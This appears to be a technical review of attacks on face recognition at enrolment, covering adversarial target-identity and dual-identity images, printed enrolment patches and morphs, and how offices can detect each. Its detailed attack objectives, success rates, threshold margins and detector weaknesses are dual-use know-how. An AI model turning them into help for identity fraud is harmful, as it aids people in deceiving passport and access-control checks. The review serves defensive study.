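Research on adversarial images mostly uses calculations instead of human viewers to judge whether an image still looks like the applicant. The simplest method is to limit how much each pixel can change, but people don't see pixels one at a time. A change of 10 brightness levels may be invisible in hair but noticeable on a smooth cheek.

Structural similarity, the measure that Rozsa and colleagues used, takes some account of this. It compares small patches of the two pictures. For a patch *x* in the original and the corresponding patch *y* in the altered picture, the score is

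[ (2*μₓμᵧ* + *c*₁)(2*σₓᵧ* + *c*₂) ] / [ (*μₓ*² + *μᵧ*² + *c*₁)(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*² + *c*₂) ]

Here *μ* is a patch's average brightness, *σ*² is the variance of its brightness, and *σₓᵧ* measures how closely the brightness levels of the two patches vary together. The small constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ keep the formula stable when a patch is very dark or smooth. Identical patches score 1, and the whole picture's score is the average over all patches.

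Suppose a patch of cheek has an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 5. Brightening every pixel by 10 keeps the details intact and gives a score of about 0.995. Randomly brightening or darkening each pixel by 10 gives a score of only about 0.52 with the usual constants. Both changes shift every pixel by the same amount, but the random one is much easier to see.

A high score doesn't establish that a picture looks like A. An alteration that reshapes the eyes might affect patches covering 5% of the picture and lower their score from 1 to 0.5. The whole picture would still score 0.975, even if the face now looked like somebody else. Conversely, moving the picture sideways by a few pixels can lower the score considerably without changing anyone's appearance. Rozsa and colleagues' high averages are good evidence that their pictures changed very little, but don't measure how many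 people would recognise the person.

An adversarial image can also look natural without looking like the applicant. Some methods edit a whole facial feature instead of adding a faint pattern, and Deb, Mistry and Parthe (2023) observe in *AdvBiom* that this can change the identity people perceive. In their examples of pixel-based attacks, the stronger attack was also more visible. A single-step attack lowered a picture's similarity score against its original to 0.27, and a repeated attack lowered it to 0.12, where a match required 0.36. Both attacks aimed only to stop the picture from matching the person it showed, which is usually easier than making it match someone else.

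A recogniser's score can't replace human judgement either. Nichols and colleagues used the ArcFace score between a manipulated picture and its source as a rough guide to how easily people would spot the manipulation. They warn that a face swap may score low but still look entirely natural to someone who has never seen the person.

Researchers can instead build a measure from human answers. For *AlignFace* (2026), people saw an original face with two edited versions and chose between the versions, producing 8,880 judgements of face similarity. *How Private is Private?* (2026), on altering faces to protect privacy, describes a human study with separate questions on naturalness, preserved characteristics and identity. Both designs would suit target-identity images and morphs.

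There seems to be no published study in which the same observers saw both kinds of image. Nichols and colleagues' survey of human experiments up to early 2022 includes morphs, deepfakes, face swaps and retouching, but no adversarial images. The two attacks can therefore be compared only indirectly, using human acceptance rates for morphs and mostly pixel limits and similarity scores for adversarial images. A direct test would make both kinds of image from the same pairs of people and ask observers, as separate questions, whether each image looks natural, shows A, and shows B.

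## How can a target-identity image be caught at enrolment?

An official who compares a target-identity image with A will see a photograph of A, so looking harder doesn't help. But software can test whether the image's embedding is where A's should be, and it can search the pixels for traces of the alteration.

### Comparing the picture with A

An embedding close to B's should be far from A's. In the earlier worked example, the target-identity image scored 0.1 against A, well below the threshold of 0.4. An office can detect this mismatch by comparing the submitted image with a trusted photograph of A, or by searching its whole collection. Ngan and Grother suggest both checks for morphs, where the warning sign is a score that is high but lower than usual, so a target-identity image should give a clearer result. The table shows what to expect if the recogniser matches the image to B and not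 to A.

| Check | Honest photograph of A | Target-identity image |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal: comparison with A's earlier photographs | Match | No match |
| Live capture of A: comparison with the submission | Match | No match |
| Renewal: search, B on file | A's earlier photographs | B's photograph, under another name |
| Renewal: search, B not on file | A's earlier photographs | Nothing |
| First application: search, B on file | Nothing | B's photograph, under another name |
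| First application: search, B not on file | Nothing | Nothing |

If A has never applied before and B isn't on file, the search gives the same result as it would for an honest applicant. This may be common in passport fraud. The travellers in the Slovenian morphing cases were Albanian citizens, so a Slovenian passport office probably didn't have their photographs. An examination board has a better chance of catching the fraud if it searches the photographs of all its candidates, because a hired expert who sits papers for several people would appear as one face under several names.

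A search can miss B even when B is on file, because it compares the picture with everyone and so needs a strict threshold. Even at a setting that accepts one stranger in 100,000, a search of a million photographs brings up about ten strangers. On a commercial service, noticeably fewer of Zhong and Deng's images matched their targets at that setting than at one that accepts one stranger in 1,000. Some images could therefore get B through a gate with a loose threshold without bringing up B's photograph in a search.

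Live capture catches the image only if the person in front of the camera is A. If B turns up instead, the recogniser will match B's face to the submitted picture, and a human has to notice that the picture shows somebody else.

At renewal, the main danger is that staff will dismiss a correct warning. Scores can also fall for innocent reasons such as ageing, and an official who investigates a failed comparison will see two photographs that obviously show the same person. The official will naturally conclude that the software made a mistake. For a suspected morph, Ngan and Grother advise rejecting the application and requesting a new, trusted photograph. The same response would work here, and the office wouldn't have to find out why the score was low.

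### When the image still matches A

The table above applies to images that no longer match A. Whether an image still matches A depends heavily on the recogniser. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, measured how often the match is lost. They altered photographs with seven published methods to make them match another person, using each of three recognisers as the surrogate. They counted the altered pictures that no longer matched the original photograph, at thresholds that accept one stranger in a thousand. The table below gives the range across the seven methods for photographs from LFW.

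| Surrogate | No longer match A on the surrogate | No longer match A on the other two recognisers |
|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 52–99% | 0–17% |
| FaceNet | 98–100% | 0.4–12% |
| MobileFace | 85–100% | 0.2–18% |

Nearly all the pictures would usually have failed a comparison with A on the recogniser used to make them, but at least 82% would have passed on an unfamiliar one. Many of those that passed were failed attacks that didn't match B either, but some matched both A and B. Pictures made by one method on MobileFace matched B 25.6% of the time, on average, on recognisers that the method had not used. An average of 10.2% stopped matching A on the other two recognisers in the table. So even if every picture that stopped matching A did match B, about 60% of the pictures that matched B still matched A.

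Zhou and colleagues explain this by noting that a recogniser has a separate boundary around each person. An image made on a surrogate may cross slightly into B's region on another recogniser without leaving A's. Imperfect transfer therefore weakens the attack but also makes it harder to detect by comparing the image with A. An attacker who knows little about the office's recogniser, which is the more realistic case, is harder to catch this way than one who has full knowledge of it.

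The comparison is most useful when the office runs the same recogniser that will later check B. An examination board can usually arrange this, but a passport office can't, because foreign border agencies choose their own software.

### Disagreement between recognisers

The office can also run the image through several independently built recognisers. If one matches it to A and another doesn't, the image deserves a closer look.

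The idea comes from work on general image classifiers. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes training several networks to agree on ordinary pictures but disagree on randomly disturbed ones, then rejecting any picture that causes too much disagreement. *Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses separate models to verify the attacked model's answer. The separate models resist the attack better because the images were built against the attacked model and affect others only as far as the attack transfers.

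How well this works depends on how different the models are. *Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense* measures the difference with the kappa statistic, (*p* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *p* is how often two models agree and *e* is how often they would agree by chance. If two models agree on 80% of pictures and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. A value near 0 indicates a diverse pair, and the group of models chosen for low kappa did best on average across ten attacks. A second recogniser from the same developer, trained on the same faces, would add little.

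For faces, an office can't compare the recognisers' embeddings directly, because each recogniser maps faces to embeddings differently. Instead, each recogniser compares the submitted image with the same reference photograph, and the office compares the results. The reference can be an earlier photograph of A, a live capture, or a photograph of B found by a search. The method can't be used on a first application if none of these is available.

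Where a photograph of A exists, disagreement between recognisers could be a strong signal. On average, Song and colleagues' altered pictures no longer matched their originals on ArcFace, which they were built to fool, but still matched them on two of the three other recognisers. Two unaltered photographs of one person should seldom produce this disagreement, since Andrews and colleagues found that different recognisers' scores for such pairs rise and fall together.

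If an image transfers so well that every recogniser matches it only to B, the recognisers agree, but the office can still catch it because none of them matches it to A. An image made on a surrogate recogniser that the office doesn't own is harder to catch. Judging by Zhou and colleagues' figures, all the office's recognisers might then match it to A, even though some would also accept B.

### Compression, cropping and printing

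Ordinary image processing can damage the alteration before anyone looks for it. JPEG compression, for example, stores the fine patterns in a picture less exactly than the coarse ones, and an adversarial change often consists largely of fine patterns.

In *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured how JPEG compression affects impersonation. They altered 1,000 celebrity photographs using one recogniser as the surrogate, then tested them on other recognisers before and after compression. The table shows the share of images altered with DFANet, Zhong and Deng's method, that matched the target. Lower quality settings mean stronger compression.

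| Recogniser tested | Uncompressed | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFace | 92.7% | 79.6% | 75.1% | 60.9% |
| IR152 | 39.1% | 30.4% | 26.4% | 21.0% |
| FaceNet | 21.3% | 15.4% | 15.1% | 10.3% |

Compression at quality 75 stopped between a seventh and just over a quarter of the previously successful images from working. Even at quality 25, which would visibly degrade a photograph, most of the images still worked on MobileFace. Guo and colleagues also showed that smoother changes survive compression better, and 92% of them still worked on MobileFace at quality 75. Compression therefore helps, but an office can't rely on it.

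Differences in cropping can make an attack less likely to succeed. Before computing an embedding, a system finds the face and crops the image around it, and different face-finding programs draw the frame differently. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) tested three attacks on 3,000 photographs, keeping the recogniser the same and varying the program that found the face. The success rate was close to 100% when the attack and the system used the same program, but fell as low as 22% when they used different ones. The choice of resizing method made almost no difference.

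Croft and colleagues studied pictures altered to stop a match with the person shown, at a threshold loose enough to accept one stranger in 20. Even with the same cropping program, the altered pixels shifted the crop slightly, and this alone weakened two of the attacks. Imitating a particular person is usually harder, so different cropping might weaken a target-identity image even more, but they didn't test this. They also found that an attacker who allows for different crops can regain much of the lost success.

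Printing and scanning should have a similar effect on a faint pattern. *Printed and Scanned* (2026) reports that they weaken single-image morph detectors, with little difference between scans at 300 and 600 dots per inch. This helps an attacker who uses a morph, because the process blurs the traces of morphing but leaves the mixture of two faces largely intact. In a target-identity image, the faint pattern makes the picture match B, so losing it would spoil the attack. This is an inference, and it applies only to faint changes. Bold printed patterns can fool recognisers, as with the adversarial spectacle frames and stickers that Deb and colleagues describe, but a passport officer would notice those.

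### Purification

An office can also try to strip out the alteration deliberately. The standard method for images, according to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), is DiffPure, which adds random noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. *Fragile by Design* (2025) explains that one parameter, *α*, sets how much of the picture remains. In the usual formula, the noisy picture is

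√*α* *x* + √(1 − *α*) *n*

where *x* is the submitted picture and *n* is random noise. Suppose *α* is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.32, or 40 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, and swamps an alteration of at most 10 levels. The diffusion model replaces the noise with plausible detail, which should no longer include the adversarial pattern.

The cleaned image may also be missing a small mole or scar. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) makes the more general criticism that noise strong enough to disrupt the attack also damages normal pixels, while weaker noise isn't enough. It proposes applying strong noise only to the pixels that matter most to the recogniser.

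A passport office would be unlikely to want a partly machine-generated face as its stored reference, but it could use the purified copy as a test. An unaltered photograph and its purified copy should have similar embeddings, whereas the embedding of a target-identity image should move away from B's when purification removes the pattern. Unlike the other embedding checks, this test would not need an earlier photograph of A, so it could help with first applications. It would fail against an alteration designed to survive purification. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) describes a method that aims to make such alterations in order to protect people's pictures from unwanted recognition.

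### Trained detectors

A detector can instead learn to recognise the traces. *FaceGuard* (2020) combines a detector with a purifier and generates its own altered faces during training, so it doesn't depend on a fixed list of known attacks. In tests on three photograph collections, with six kinds of attack that were not used in its training, it classified 98.7% to 99.8% of pictures correctly. Its purifier was less successful. Under attack, ArcFace accepted 34% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 0.1%, and purification raised this to only 77%.

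High scores of this kind can depend on the photographs used. *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations* (2023) describes a detector trained on real faces and artificially disturbed copies of them. The detector was almost perfect on LFW, but the version trained on LFW failed on altered faces from CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-quality celebrity portraits. Both collections come from the web, so a passport office would need evidence that a detector works on its own portraits, which are taken by many photographers with different cameras.

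### The IJCB 2025 challenge

The most relevant public test took place at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes its two competition tracks. In the detection track, software had to classify a single photograph as clean or adversarial. In the resilience track, a recogniser had to keep working despite the attacks.

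The organisers supplied training pictures from LFW and CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, along with versions altered by ten methods:

- Five methods change the picture in repeated small steps along the gradient, some with variations that improve transfer. One of the five concentrates the changes in patches.
- Three search for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.
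- One alters a limited number of influential pixels.
- One works by trial and error, without gradients.

The organisers built all the images on ArcFace, which took no further part, so every attack had to transfer.

The final test used undisclosed, good-quality photographs similar to those in visa applications. It contained 11,000 pairs showing the same person and 100,000 pairs showing different people. From these, the organisers made 44,000 images intended to prevent a match and 220,000 intended to impersonate someone. They used four methods. A patch-based gradient attack and a gradient attack calculated at several image sizes produced all the impersonation images. The other two methods corrupted the picture by drawing a grid of black lines over the face or by altering the most significant part of each pixel value. Only the patch-based method had appeared in the training data.

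The table gives the detection results. The last column is the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial picture as more suspicious than a random clean one.

| Submission | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 (winner) | 0.19% | 3.47% | 99.95% |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 16.98% | 99.92% |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 98.88% |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 99.67% |
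| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 46.61% |

The winning detector was a small neural network designed to pick up fine detail. It was trained to identify each of the ten training attacks separately, then combined their scores into a single result by adding them. Team-Roma gave its network the photograph together with processed copies, including some at different compression levels. SaeidUCC's detector did not flag any images.

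BioLab's two submissions ranked pictures almost equally well, but one raised nearly five times as many false alarms. They differed in training time and in the threshold, so setting a threshold on one set of photographs and using it on another is evidently a separate problem from ranking them. An office with 10,000 honest applications a day would have to investigate about 350 of them if it used the winning detector and about 43 if it used Team-Roma's.

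Most of Team-Roma's misses probably came from the black grids, on which its ranking score fell to 77%. This weakness matters little at enrolment, because no applicant would submit a passport photograph with a grid across the face. The top detectors were almost perfect on most of the gradient attacks, which are much closer to target-identity images.

In the resilience track, the organisers calculated a robustness score by multiplying the share of attacks that failed by 1 minus the equal error rate. The equal error rate is a recogniser's error rate when its threshold makes false matches and false non-matches equally common. The table gives the overall scores and the results for impersonation.

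| Submission | Equal error rate on clean pictures | Patch-based impersonation succeeded | Multi-size impersonation succeeded | Overall robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-Roma (winner) | 4.1% | 19.8% | 6.1% | 0.51 |
| Gradient Ascent, better entry | 12.9% | 13.9% | 10.9% | 0.42 |
| SaeidUCC | 39.2% | 46.8% | 47.1% | 0.24 |

Team-Roma blurred each picture slightly before passing it to an existing recogniser. This method worked better overall than Gradient Ascent's elaborate image restoration, but how much the blur helped is uncertain. The adversarial images were made using a different recogniser, so many would probably have failed to fool this one anyway, and the results don't include a test without the blur. An equal error rate of 4.1% on clean, well-lit portraits is also far too high for a passport office.

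### Attacks outside the tests

All the organisers' impersonation images came from gradient methods, and newer attacks may not leave the same traces. *Adv-TGD* (2026) uses a diffusion model to work the target's identity into a realistic face while preserving its texture, expression and lighting. Deb and colleagues had already found that images from their trained generator withstood defences better than ordinary pixel changes, which denoising can remove. A detector trained to find pixel noise may miss such images. But the more an attack changes the face, the greater the risk that the face no longer looks like A.

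*UniShield* (2026) takes a broader approach, using one system to look for adversarial faces alongside printed photographs, replayed video, face swaps and other manipulations. It draws on 28,706 videos, of which 1,800 show live people, so it is better suited to checking someone in front of a camera than a photograph sent in with a form.

An attacker who knows how a detector works can also design the image to evade it. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) notes that researchers have shown how to bypass many detection schemes, and that schemes designed for object recognition often fail on face verification. The IJCB images were not designed to evade the competing detectors, so the winning miss rate of 0.19% applies to attackers who ignore the detector. The challenge also does not describe any printing or scanning, which could remove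 the traces a detector needs while leaving part of the attack intact.

### Is it easier than catching a morph?

Detection scores look much better for adversarial images than for morphs, but they come from different tests. Team-Roma's detector missed 8.7% of adversarial images at a false alarm rate of 0.43%, using only the submitted photograph. The leading morph detector that Ngan described in May 2026 missed about 28% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1%, even with a trusted photograph for comparison. NIST's morphs include high-quality ones with almost no visible traces, made by methods that developers have never seen, while the IJCB test had only four kinds of attack, two of them crude. No published test seems to have put both kinds of doctored photograph, made from the same people, through the same checks.

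The usual argument that target-identity images are easier to catch than morphs is that only a morph has to match A, so a comparison with A should expose a target-identity image. Zhou and colleagues' results support this when the office uses the recogniser that the attacker worked on. When it uses a different one, most target-identity images still match A and are little easier to catch than morphs. If a first-time applicant has no photograph on file, the office can't make the comparison. The claim then depends on pixel detectors, which have done very well against gradient attacks in digital files but are unproven on photographs from a real passport office.

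## Can an adversarial image match both people?

An adversarial image can match both people if its maker optimizes its embedding for similarity to both A's and B's. The picture still looks like A, but its embedding lies between the two, as a morph's does. Such a dual-identity image can therefore pass a comparison with A's earlier photographs, which many ordinary target-identity images fail.

### The objective and its trade-off

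Let *s*₁ be the altered picture's similarity score against A and *s*₂ its score against B. AdvFaceGAN, the method of Huang and colleagues, penalises a low value of either. In simplified form, it minimises

(1 − *s*₂) + *η* (1 − *s*₁)

where *η* sets how much the score against A counts. Separate penalties keep the change hard to see. If *η* is 1, this is the identity penalty that MIPGAN uses to make morphs, apart from a constant factor. The difference is that MIPGAN redraws the whole face, while AdvFaceGAN adds a faint change to an existing photograph.

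If *η* is 0, the formula describes an ordinary target-identity attack. If *η* is negative, it rewards pictures that no longer match A. Zhou and colleagues use this kind of objective because they assume that attackers want to avoid being recognised and facing legal consequences. *Adv-TGD* also includes a term that suppresses similarity to the person shown. Suppressing that similarity doesn't suit fraud at enrolment, where A must still match A's own record.

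Because embeddings lie on a sphere, giving up a little similarity to B can add a lot of similarity to A. Suppose A's and B's embeddings are 90 degrees apart, and the altered picture's embedding is on the shortest path between them, 80 degrees from A and 10 from B. It scores 0.17 against A and 0.98 against B. Moving it 10 degrees towards A raises its score against A to 0.34 and lowers its score against B only to 0.94. This advantage shrinks as the embedding moves closer to A, and at the halfway point a small further move lowers the score against B as much as it raises the score against A.

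In one comparison on the recogniser FaceNet, Huang and colleagues found that adding the term for A raised the average score against A from 0.39 to 0.48 and lowered the score against B from 0.56 to 0.53, so the gain was about three times the loss. The share of pictures that matched B fell from 79% to 75%, but the share that matched both people rose from 30% to 42%.

They also varied how much the picture could change. Lightly altered pictures stayed close to A and heavily altered ones ended up close to B, so the share that matched both was highest in between. In one well-balanced version, the pictures had an average similarity of 0.52 to each person. A perfect morph of two strangers would score 0.71 against each, so these pictures' embeddings were about equally far from both people but far from the shortest path between them.

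### An insider in the staff database

Huang and colleagues set their attack in a workplace where face recognition controls attendance and an administrator asks employees to submit photographs. An employee (A) wants to let in an outsider (B). A submits an altered photograph, the administrator sees A's face in it, and the system checks it against the photographs of A already on file. If it passes, both A and B can use A's record. The paper is inconsistent about whose photograph the method alters, but the administrator's check makes sense only if the picture looks like A.

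One illustrated case used the face recognition service of the Chinese cloud provider Aliyun. B's genuine photograph scored below 15% against each of A's three stored photographs, while the service's default search threshold is about 68%. The altered picture scored 72%, 73% and 69% against the same three, meeting the 69% minimum that Aliyun recommends for adding a picture to a person's record. Another photograph of B then scored 70% against the altered picture, enough for B to pass as A.

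These margins are small. The lowest of A's scores only just reached the recommended value, and all four comparisons would have failed at 75%, the strictest threshold Aliyun recommends for comparing two faces. Huang and colleagues report no test with real administrators. They infer from measures such as structural similarity, which averaged about 0.94, that the pictures would pass a human check. The pictures were only 112 by 112 pixels, which might be enough for an attendance machine but is far too small for a passport.

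### How often the images match both people

Research on adversarial faces usually counts an attack as successful if the picture matches B. Huang and colleagues add a second success rate for pictures that match both A and B, as the MMPMR requires for morphs. The table gives this second rate for three commercial services, with the share that matched B in brackets. At the thresholds used, the services accept one stranger in 10,000. SiblingAttack (2023) and MI-FGSM (2018) are gradient methods whose objective has no term for A.

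| Service | AdvFaceGAN | SiblingAttack | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliyun | 62% (79%) | 17% (82%) | 34% (37%) |
| Tencent | 58% (77%) | 40% (85%) | 50% (51%) |
| Face++ | 68% (90%) | 52% (92%) | 65% (67%) |

SiblingAttack matched B most often, but its pictures often stopped matching A. MI-FGSM matched B less often, but nearly all of its pictures that matched B also matched A. AdvFaceGAN matched both people most often on all three services, though it was only three percentage points ahead of MI-FGSM on Face++. At thresholds that accept one stranger in 1,000, its rate of matching both rose to between 80% and 90%.

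The comparison favours AdvFaceGAN because Huang and colleagues trained it on several surrogate recognisers but made the gradient methods' images for this test using ArcFace alone. In a separate experiment, increasing AdvFaceGAN's surrogates from one to four raised the share of images that matched both people from 69% to 88% on a recogniser not used in training. Some of its lead over the older methods may therefore come from the extra surrogates rather than the term for A.

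The rates are probably also too high for every method. The test used 110 photographs from LFW, apparently one for each person, so matching A meant that an altered photograph matched its own original. Tests of morphs normally compare the morph with other photographs of the two people.

Results on three research recognisers that weren't among the surrogates show how much the term for A contributes. The last row is for AdvFaceGAN without that term or the structural-similarity penalty.

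| Method | MobileFace | SphereFace | CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFaceGAN | 96% | 82% | 94% |
| MI-FGSM | 97% | 85% | 79% |
| AdvFaceGAN without the two terms | 79% | 82% | 92% |

MI-FGSM transferred slightly better than Huang and colleagues' method on two of the three recognisers, although they say theirs transfers best. The two extra terms helped considerably on MobileFace but hardly at all on the others. Most pictures still matched both people on an unfamiliar recogniser even without any reward for similarity to A.

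This supports Zhou and colleagues' explanation that imperfect transfer moves a picture into B's region without moving it out of A's. On ArcFace, where MI-FGSM had access to the model's internals, all of the attack's pictures matched B and only 6% matched both people. The match with A is hard to remove even on purpose. Zhou and colleagues extended seven published attacks with their own method for pushing pictures away from A. At least 62% of the altered LFW photographs still matched A on recognisers other than the surrogate, although many of those didn't match B. In a separate test with another attack, the share still matching A fell to 55% on one recogniser.

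The deliberate method therefore matters most when the attacker knows the recogniser well, because images from ordinary attacks then tend to stop matching A. Like morphing, the deliberate method works poorly when the two people differ too much. AdvFaceGAN's images often failed to match B when A and B were of different genders or had different skin tones.

### A patch worn at enrolment

A dual-identity record can be made without editing the image file. *UniID* (Wu, Cheng et al., 2024) describes a printed patch that an insider, A, wears on the face while enrolling. The patch moves the embedding of the enrolled picture towards the average of several other people's embeddings. Nobody wears anything afterwards. Most of A's face stays uncovered, so A can usually still match the record. In one example, the scores of two other people rose from about 0.2 to 0.43 and 0.31, above the threshold of 0.24,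 while A's score fell by only about 0.1.

Wu and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if every additional person matched the enrolled picture. They didn't require A to match it. The table shows how the success rate fell as they added people.

| Test | One other person | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six recognisers that they could inspect, average | 99% | 87% | 69% |
| Three that they treated as unknown, average | 96% | 71% | 34% |
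| Two commercial systems, digital pictures | 81–86% | 27–45% | 12–20% |
| Two commercial systems, real patches and 20 volunteers | 86–87% | 41–47% | At most 2% |

Adding people makes the attack harder because one embedding has to be close enough to all of theirs. In early trials with randomly chosen people, the success rate was 90% with one other person, 22% with two and 3% with three. Wu and colleagues did better by choosing people whose embeddings were close to A's and to each other's. In very bright light, the success rate in the physical test fell to about 10%.

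Raising the threshold was a poor defence. On one recogniser, the attack still worked for one other person at a threshold of 0.6, which would have made the system reject nearly 40% of genuine users.

The patch is easy to see, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it could alert a guard. Their attack relies on enrolment being unsupervised, and 85% of the 52 people in their survey said nobody had supervised theirs. Unsupervised enrolment may be common for office doors and phone apps, but a patch across the face would break the rules for passport photographs. The tested systems also used ordinary colour cameras, while some face recognition systems use infrared light at night.

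### How practical are these attacks?

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* that earlier researchers assume attackers have unrealistic powers. Some attacks require access to the recogniser's training data, and others require heavy computation for each new attacker. Chen and colleagues class UniID as a form of morphing because its maker needs photographs of everyone who will use the record and it stops working as the number of attackers approaches ten. They also object that morphs can't pass a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera.

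These objections matter to a criminal who wants to sell access to strangers, but much less to two people who share one record. B is a willing partner and can supply a photograph. If the office accepts submitted files, there may be no liveness check at enrolment, and at verification B presents a real face. Wu and colleagues make a similar mistake when they say that a morph can get into a system only through a cyberattack. The Slovenian smugglers' customers travelled on passports with morphed photographs, obtained through ordinary applications.

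Chen and colleagues propose their own attack, FIBA, which needs no photographs of the later users. An insider enrols while wearing a specially designed patch, and anyone who wears the same patch can then pass as the insider. The attack succeeded in up to 100% of attempts in some tests, including tests on commercial devices. But FIBA brings back the risk that UniID was meant to avoid, because every user has to wear the patch at every check. *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) describes an earlier attack at registration that uses controlled lighting. Chen and colleagues call this morphing too, although it doesn't blend two photographs.

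### Two meanings of "adversarial morphing"

The name is even more misleading in Wang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues' *Amora* (2019), which calls its method an "adversarial morphing attack". Amora takes a photograph of one person and warps the face slightly by moving pixels in patterns learned from artificial smiles. It doesn't use a second person's face, and the only aim is to make the recogniser misidentify the person, so there is no chosen B.

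At the strongest settings, Amora succeeded about 60% of the time on two recognisers. But on one of them, about a third of the attempts succeeded even at the weakest settings, which barely changed the pictures. That recogniser would probably have made many of those mistakes on the unaltered pictures too.

By contrast, O'Haire, Soleymani and colleagues (2021) create true morphs in *Adversarially Perturbed Wavelet-based Morphed Face Generation*. They blend photographs of two look-alikes, then add an adversarial change to help the result fool morph detectors as well as people. The software this change targets is the morph detector rather than the face recognition system.

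### Two questions that sort the attacks

Since the names are unreliable, it is better to ask separately whose face people see in a picture and whose embedding it matches. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (Nazari, Branco and Jourdan, 2023) comes close to this. It describes an attack by its visible "source face", the set of people it should match and the set it should avoid matching. However, its classification uses only the sizes of the two sets. An image that shows A and matches both A and B would therefore fall into the same class as a morph of A and B, although a guard would treat B very differently in the two cases.

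Some attacks try to match far more than two people. With full access to one recogniser, Nazari and colleagues made nine nearly identical pictures of one person that together matched 57% to 59% of the people in a test collection. In *Universal Adversarial Spoofing Attacks against Face Recognition*, Amada, Liew and colleagues (2021) made faint changes that caused one face to match many people, including people who weren't in the training data. On one recogniser, the attack could imitate 99% of the people tested. A "master face" is also meant to match many people, but it is often artificial. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) studies how to match a stored embedding without knowing what it is.

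Andrews and colleagues point out that the simplest way to corrupt a face database is to store one person's unaltered photograph under another person's name. The table shows the answers to the two questions for each kind of picture, where A is the person who submits it.

| Picture | Whose face people see | Whose embedding it matches |
|---|---|---|
| B's own photograph under A's name | B | B |
| Target-identity image | A | B |
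| Images from Zhou and colleagues and *Adv-TGD* | A | B, and preferably not A |
| Amora | A, slightly reshaped | Preferably not A; no chosen person |
| AdvFaceGAN | A | A and B |
| Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis's redrawn photograph | A | A and B |
| UniID | A, wearing a patch | A and one or more others |
| FIBA | A, wearing a patch | Anyone who wears the same patch |
| Attack with controlled lighting | A, under special light | People who reproduce the light |
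| Images from Amada and colleagues | The person in the original photograph | Many people |
| Master face | Often an artificial person | Many people |
| Images from Kim and colleagues | An artificial person | B |
| Landmark morph; Arc2Morph, by Di Domenico and colleagues | A blend of A and B | A and B |
| Perturbed morph from O'Haire and colleagues | A blend of A and B | A and B |

The first answer determines how people respond to the picture, and the second determines how machines do. AdvFaceGAN's pictures therefore work like morphs at an automated gate, but like target-identity images when a guard checks them.

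Whether an adversarial image also matches A can depend on the recogniser, so an image made to match only B may match both people at a real office.

Template inversion, the method of Colbois and colleagues, is harder to classify on the first question because the person making the image chooses its embedding but has less control over what viewers see. If viewers accept the face as either A or B, it works as a morph. If they see a stranger, it is closer to Kim and colleagues' artificial faces, although it matches two people instead of one.

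## Why is a morph hard to detect from the photograph alone?

A morph matches two people because it mixes their faces. Software that has only the submitted photograph can't check for a mixture, since it has no other picture of A or B. A single-image detector therefore has to look for traces of the morphing process, such as ghosting and blur. A morph can lose these traces and still resemble both people.

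According to Biometric Update, Ivanovska told the May 2026 workshop that detecting morphs is also hard because methods of making them keep changing, real passport photographs vary a great deal, and false alarms are expensive.

### Traces of morphing

Some traces of morphing are visible, such as ghosted hair and doubled edges. Ngan and Grother advise examiners to check the irises, nostrils, lips and eyebrows, and to look for uneven skin and anatomically impossible features.

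Other traces are statistical. One of the older texture measures, local binary patterns, compares each pixel with its eight neighbours and records a 1 for each neighbour that is at least as bright and a 0 for each darker one. Each pixel therefore gets one of 256 patterns, and the detector counts how often each occurs. Blended skin tends to be smoother than real skin, which changes the counts.

A detector can also split the photograph into wave patterns, from coarse ones that span the face to fine ones a few pixels wide. Averaging two faces weakens the fine patterns, and a generator may make patterns of certain widths unusually strong when it enlarges its image.

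Camera noise provides another clue. Every sensor adds slight random variations in brightness. If the noise in both original photographs has standard deviation *σ* and is unrelated, a blend with weight *c* has noise of

*σ* √((1 − *c*)² + *c*²)

An equal blend reduces the noise to 0.71*σ*, so noise of 4 brightness levels falls to 2.8. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, it falls only to 3.0. Part of the noise is a fixed pattern that differs from sensor to sensor, so a morph of photographs from two cameras may contain faint copies of both patterns.

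Most recent detectors are neural networks trained on labelled examples to distinguish morphs from genuine photographs. Their developers don't have to specify which traces of morphing to look for, but a network may learn only the traces in its training examples.

Some developers avoid this by training without morphs. Their detectors may look for unusual image quality or measure how well a network can reconstruct the picture. *Emergent Morphing Attack Detection in Open Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Ivanovska and Štruc, 2026) compares detectors by their equal error rate, which is the error rate when misses and false alarms are equally common. Guessing gives 50%. Two detectors based on image quality averaged 28% and 31%, and one based on reconstruction averaged 11%.

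### New generators leave new traces

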